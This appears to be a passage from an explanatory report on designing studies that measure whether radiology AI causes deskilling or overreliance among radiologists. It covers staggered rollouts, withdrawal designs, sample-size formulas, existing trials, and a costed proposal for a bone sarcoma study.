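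In April 2026 the FDA refused a request to exempt several kinds of radiology AI, including software for diagnosing lesions suspected to be cancer, from 510(k) review before sale. Its reasons included variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI products through 510(k) review in 2025.

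Reporting guidelines cover what researchers should publish, not how they should design a study. STARD-AI is for diagnostic accuracy studies and calls for details of the data used to develop and test the software. DECIDE-AI, for early use with real patients, is the most relevant to overreliance because researchers following it should report when users disagreed with the software or changed their minds because of it. CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials and calls for an explanation of how the software's output contributed to decisions and an analysis of its errors. In a trial with only a few dozen AI mistakes, the researchers could publish each one alongside the radiologist's decision.

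## Studies that can show whether unaided skill declines

A reader study lasts a few weeks, so it can measure benefit and overreliance but not deskilling. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same radiologists without AI twice, once before they start using it and again months or years later. They also need a comparison group of similar radiologists who never had AI, because performance can change over that time for other reasons.

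Suppose the radiologists who use AI detect 80% of tumours unaided at the start and 74% two years later, while those without AI go from 80% to 78%. The decline linked to AI is:

(80 − 74) − (80 − 78) = 4 percentage points

The test also has to count false alarms, because a radiologist can find more tumours just by calling more scans abnormal. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a measure that combines the two:

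d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. A reader who guesses has a d′ of 0. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 74% and the false-alarm rate stays the same, d′ falls by 0.2.

Every reader in the English breast screening programme takes an annual test called PERFORMS, which has 60 difficult mammograms. *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test* (Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues, 2023) covers eight years of results, including 2020, when the pandemic greatly reduced the number of mammograms readers saw at work. Average sensitivity that year was 94.9%, compared with 89.6% over all eight years, but specificity was 78.9%, compared with 82.7%. These averages give a d′, a measure of how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue,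 of about 2.4 for 2020 and 2.2 overall. The readers were no worse at making that distinction in 2020, but they recalled women more readily.

Michalopoulou and colleagues think the lack of practice was partly responsible. However, the test uses new mammograms every year, and some sets are harder than others. In 2019, before the pandemic, sensitivity was only 85.0% and specificity was as low as in 2020. Across the eight years, d′ ranged from about 1.8 to 2.5, a spread more than three times the 0.2 decline in the example above. In a study of deskilling that used a new set each year, a hard set could easily look like a loss of skill.

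### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The simplest study compares unaided detection before and after a hospital introduces AI. Gan and Gan point out that this design can show a decline but cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort, changes in the patients or wider trends.

For the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, Pedersen and colleagues report how often doctors found polyps in patients with each reason for examination. The mix of reasons among the inexperienced doctors' patients changed between the first and last phases. At the reported rates, that change alone would raise detection by about three percentage points, which is enough to hide a three-point drop caused by loss of skill.

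Comparing doctors who use AI a lot with those who use it little cannot reliably show whether AI use reduces unaided skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that doctors are likely to get more AI support on harder cases. If heavy users later do worse alone, the reason may be that their cases were harder.

### Four designs

Each of the following designs removes some of these problems but leaves others.

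| Design | What it rules out | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staggered introduction across hospitals | Trends that affect all hospitals, such as the season | No comparison group once every hospital has AI |
| Random withdrawal of AI | Differences between readers who keep AI and those who lose it | Whether skill had already fallen for good |
| Random days without AI | Differences between patients seen with and without AI | Any change since before AI arrived |
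| Archived cases at 0, 6, 12 and 24 months | Changes in patients and workload | Readers know it is a test and may learn from it |

In a staggered trial, hospitals start using AI at different times. Suppose 40 hospitals agree to adopt it. Researchers divide them at random into four groups of ten, which start at months 6, 12, 18 and 24, and test all the radiologists unaided every six months. At month 12, just before the second group starts, the first group has used AI for six months and the other three have not used it. If unaided scores have fallen only in the first group, AI is the likely cause. Sánchez describes a trial in acute stroke care with this design, so it is feasible in hospitals.

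The weakness of a staggered rollout is that the comparison group shrinks as more hospitals start using AI. By month 30, when the first group reaches two years of use, every hospital has started. Measuring a slow decline would require some hospitals to wait the full two years. Even then, radiologists at those hospitals might use AI on shifts elsewhere or ask a chatbot, so researchers would need to record any such use.

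In a withdrawal study, researchers could switch off the AI for a random half of the radiologists after a year of use, then test everyone unaided three months later. If the half without AI do better, the earlier decline was at least partly temporary. If both halves do equally well, either nobody lost skill or the loss is lasting, and only a comparison with radiologists who never had AI can show which. This design would test Pedersen and colleagues' explanation for why the Polish study found a decline and theirs did not.

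*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with members of the public that included such a comparison. In one, participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and then on three more after the researchers removed the AI without warning. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and people with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. Weaker participants were therefore more likely to stay in the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap was smaller, with scores of 71% and 77%. A study of radiologists likewise needs to test them unaided before any of them have the software.

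A study could hide the AI's output from radiologists on randomly chosen days. If staff do not move patients between days, this gives a fair comparison of aided and unaided work in the same period. Without earlier measurements, however, it cannot show whether unaided work has become worse.

Regular days without AI may also preserve the skill they are meant to measure. A study with too many of these days could find no decline even if radiologists with constant AI would have lost skill. Gan and Gan describe US rules that require regular practice to maintain skill. Reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In the survey *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, 70% of 118 specialists in lung procedures supported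 governance rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI.

Researchers could collect old scans with known diagnoses, divide them into four sets and have every radiologist read a different set unaided at 0, 6, 12 and 24 months. In each group, a quarter of the radiologists would start with each set and then rotate through the others. Every set would then appear equally often at every date, so a harder set could not be mistaken for a decline in skill.

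People may read differently in a test than at work. For common cancers, researchers can check how well a test reflects ordinary practice. James, Cornford and Jenkins compared the PERFORMS scores of 452 breast screening readers with their detection and recall rates at work over three years. Nobody could make this comparison for bone sarcomas, because a general radiologist sees about one every six years.

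Taking the tests could also improve radiologists' skill. A radiologist who took four tests with 20 sarcomas each would see 80 sarcomas in two years, as many as in 16 ordinary careers, so researchers should withhold the answers until the end of the study. The practice might still prevent the decline that the study is meant to find, even though the comparison group would get the same practice. If a random quarter of the radiologists skipped the tests at 6 and 12 months, researchers could see whether the extra practice had made a difference.

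### How many cases a study needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂, each period needs about this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in the Polish study, this gives 7.85 × 0.377 ÷ 0.0036, or about 820 colonoscopies per period, assuming AI affects every doctor equally. If the true change varied between doctors with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a study of 19 doctors would need about 1,150 colonoscopies per period. If the standard deviation were ten points, the study would need more than 19 doctors, however many colonoscopies they performed.

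This sample-size calculation is easy to get wrong. Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370 per phase, so 688 per group was enough only if they combined the two groups. Within one group, they had about a 50% chance of detecting that rise.

Results for individual doctors are even less reliable. With 100 colonoscopies per phase, the margin of error on one doctor's change is about ±13 points. None of the six experienced doctors clearly changed by more than chance would explain, although Pedersen and colleagues count three as having lost skill and three as having gained it.

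For a rare tumour, a before-and-after comparison would need an impossible number of scans. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 74% takes about 770 tumours in each period, before and after AI is introduced. If one scan in 5,000 shows the tumour, each period needs about 4 million scans. Even if every patient in England with a bone sarcoma or giant cell tumour took part, reaching 770 diagnoses would take 16 months. Researchers would also have to identify every tumour that the radiologists missed.

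The solution is to have many radiologists read the same archived tumours. The smallest difference that such a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly:

2.8 × √{(2 ÷ R) × [2p(1 − p) ÷ n + s²]}

R is the number of radiologists in each group, n the number of tumours in each test, p the radiologists' sensitivity at the start, and s the standard deviation of the true change in sensitivity across radiologists. With 80 radiologists per group, 20 tumours per test, a starting sensitivity of 80% and an s of five points, the smallest difference in decline between the groups that the study could reliably detect is six percentage points. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because radiologists at the same hospital may change in similar ways and a decline may affect some tumours more than others.

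The result would apply to the group, not to any one radiologist. Gan and Gan calculate that even a test with 100 abnormal and 100 normal cases measures one radiologist's d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is larger than the 0.2 decline in the earlier example.

### Lost skill or less effort

A radiologist's unaided score may fall because they have lost the ability to recognise a tumour or because they are not trying as hard. According to Scientific American, the Polish researchers suggested that constant exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Lost skill calls for retraining, but effort might improve as soon as radiologists know that the software is off and that someone will check their work.

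Paying for correct answers is the most direct way to tell these apart. *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, in the AEA RCT Registry, describes an experiment in which radiologists read scans with and without AI, and a random half of the answers carried a financial incentive. The same method would work in an unaided test. The table gives invented results after two years.

| Radiologists | Tumours found, no bonus | Tumours found, bonus for correct answers |
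| --- | --- | --- |
| Used AI for two years | 70% | 78% |
| Never had AI | 80% | 82% |
| Gap | 10 points | 4 points |

In this example, the bonus removes six of the ten points, so those six are probably due to effort. The other four suggest lost skill, although the bonus may have been too small to get everyone's full attention.

Viewing time is another clue. If the AI users spend 40 seconds on each X-ray and the others spend 60, the AI users may be searching less. Researchers should also check whether AI users find as many tumours as before but take much longer. If so, they may have lost some skill and made up for it with effort, which would be harder on a busy day.

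Eye tracking can show whether a radiologist looked at a bone tumour they missed. If they looked straight at it and called it harmless, they probably failed to recognise it. A radiologist who never looked at that part of the bone may have been careless or lost the habit of searching there. If they do search there when offered a bonus, they still know how to.

Liu and colleagues measured effort by counting how often people skipped a problem. In their second experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 10% of the last problems, while the other group skipped 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. At those rates, skipping would explain only about two points of the six-point gap between the groups. The rest could also reflect lower effort, because nobody earned more for correct answers. People seem unlikely to have lost skill in a session of about 15 minutes.

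Radiologists may try harder in a test than they do at work, so a test on archived images could miss a loss of effort. Researchers could check for this with common findings such as fractures. They would hide the AI output on some ordinary days, have experts reread a sample of the X-rays from those days, and compare the share of fractures missed with the share at hospitals that never had AI.

### When there is little skill to lose

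A general radiologist may be poor at recognising a rare tumour even before using AI. If they can name a particular sarcoma in only 10% of cases, their accuracy can fall by at most ten percentage points, and a study designed to detect a six-point fall would detect a decline only if they lost most of their ability. In the knee X-ray study, the two weakest juniors did little better than guessing without AI, so they had almost no skill to lose.

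A study should therefore measure decisions that general radiologists can already make fairly well. The Belgian general radiologists were much better at judging whether a tumour was malignant than at naming it, so a decline would be easier to detect in referral decisions than in naming tumours.

Researchers could also run a pilot with radiologists outside the study and choose tumours that between 50% and 90% of them refer. Tumours that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information about skill. Researchers should not select only the radiologists who score well on the first test, because regression to the mean would then look like a loss of skill.

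Musculoskeletal tumour specialists would be a useful additional group to study because they have more skill to lose. If they kept their skill, that would not show that general radiologists would too, because specialists see enough sarcomas to keep their skills practised.

### Registered and running trials

The closest registered trial is the University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, which randomly assigns ten trainees at a Greek hospital to learn colonoscopy with or without AI and then swaps the groups. The main outcome is the share of adenomas they miss after the first year and again after the swap, which is closer to a measure of skill than the detection rate is. According to MediFind's *Endoscopy Clinical Trials*, the trial began in February 2026 and should finish in July 2027, which leaves only about five months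 after the first year. It tests whether trainees acquire a skill rather than whether qualified doctors lose one, and with ten participants it could detect only a very large effect.

ACCEPT, a much larger colonoscopy trial, began in Poland in November 2021 and had 10,000 participants in six countries by April 2024, according to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*. It assigns patients to colonoscopy with or without AI and will follow them for bowel cancer and death. The same doctors may work in both groups, so the trial lacks a group of doctors who never had AI. But new hospitals keep joining, and if they supplied their detection rates from before they joined, researchers could treat their different starting dates as a staggered, non-random introduction of AI.

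Two registered radiology studies measure reliance on AI but not later skill. In one, listed in the ISRCTN trial registry, participants diagnose wrist X-rays alone, then see a brief or detailed AI output and may change their answer, all in a single session. The other, listed by Syfrah, aims to enrol 159 intern doctors in Palestine for radiology exams that differ only in the AI assistant.

The English EDITH trial offers a better opportunity. It will compare breast screening with and without AI in 660,000 women over four years, according to the University of Warwick. Its primary outcomes are cancer detection and recall, but researchers could also compare the PERFORMS scores of readers who use AI with those of readers who do not. English readers already take PERFORMS every year, apparently without AI. Both groups would read the same mammograms in the same year, so differences in difficulty between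 test sets would not affect the comparison. This would be a cheap way to study deskilling in a common cancer.

None of these trials measures benefit, overreliance and unaided skill in the same readers, and none concerns rare tumours.

### One study of benefit, overreliance and skill

A national or European network of sarcoma centres could run such a study with bone X-rays. The centres would supply archived cases, and the study would need 160 general radiologists to read them, four from each of 40 general hospitals. It would also need software that checks every bone X-ray for both fractures and tumours. Radiologists would use that kind of software every day, so it could affect how they search.

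Half the hospitals, chosen at random, would get the software at the start. The others would wait two years.

| Month | Hospitals with AI (20) | Waiting hospitals (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Unaided test, then AI begins | Unaided test |
| 6 and 12 | Unaided test | Unaided test |
| 24 | Unaided test, then a session with AI | Unaided test, then a session with AI |
| 24–27 | Ten hospitals lose AI and ten keep it | AI begins |
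| 27 | Unaided test | No test |

Each unaided test would have 20 sarcomas and 80 other X-rays, including normal ones and harmless growths. Half the answers would carry a bonus. The main outcome would be the change in the share of sarcomas that radiologists refer, compared between the two groups of hospitals. The study would also report false alarms. A quarter of the radiologists would skip the tests at 6 and 12 months.

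The session with AI would measure benefit and overreliance. Each radiologist would read 200 new X-rays, half with AI and half without. The first part would include 40 sarcomas on which the software made its usual mistakes. The last part would include 20 sarcomas that the software had missed, mixed with X-rays it had read correctly. Because this session would come after the unaided test at month 24, it could not affect the main result.

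It would also help distinguish overreliance from lost skill, which ordinary reader studies cannot do. If radiologists with two years of experience with the software miss more of those 20 sarcomas than first-time users, familiarity has probably increased overreliance. If they also miss more of them without AI, that would suggest lost skill instead.

Withdrawing AI from ten hospitals after month 24 would show whether any decline was temporary. With only 40 radiologists in each group, this part of the study could detect a recovery of about nine points but not a small one.

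**Stopping rule.** An independent committee would examine the results at month 12. The hospitals with AI would switch it off if unaided sensitivity had fallen by at least eight points more there than in the other hospitals, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. The radiologists would take another test three months later to see whether they had recovered. If the committee found no decline, the study should still continue, since skill may take longer than a year to fade.

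The committee could not rely on statistics from real patients because there would be too few cases. If each radiologist sees one sarcoma every six years, the 160 radiologists would see about 53 in two years, or about 27 in each group. The committee would instead have to review each delayed diagnosis individually, and suspend the software if it repeatedly gave reassuring results for tumours that radiologists had found suspicious.

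The five sets of unaided tests would need 100 sarcoma cases, and the session with AI would need another 40. Finding the 20 cases that the software missed would take about 100 more patients, as in the reader study of general radiologists. The total is 240 patients, about as many as England has in five months, so an archive covering a few years would be enough for bone sarcomas as a group. A rare type such as adamantinoma would need a European archive.

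Each radiologist would spend about 15 hours on the tests, at a minute and a half per X-ray. At an assumed £150 an hour, their time would cost £360,000 in total. Collecting and checking the cases might cost £300,000, software for 40 hospitals £1.2 million, and research staff for four years £1.1 million. These rough guesses add up to about £3 million, little more than a quarter of the £11 million in government support that EDITH received, according to pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny*. If hospitals were going to buy the software anyway, the research would cost less than £2 million.
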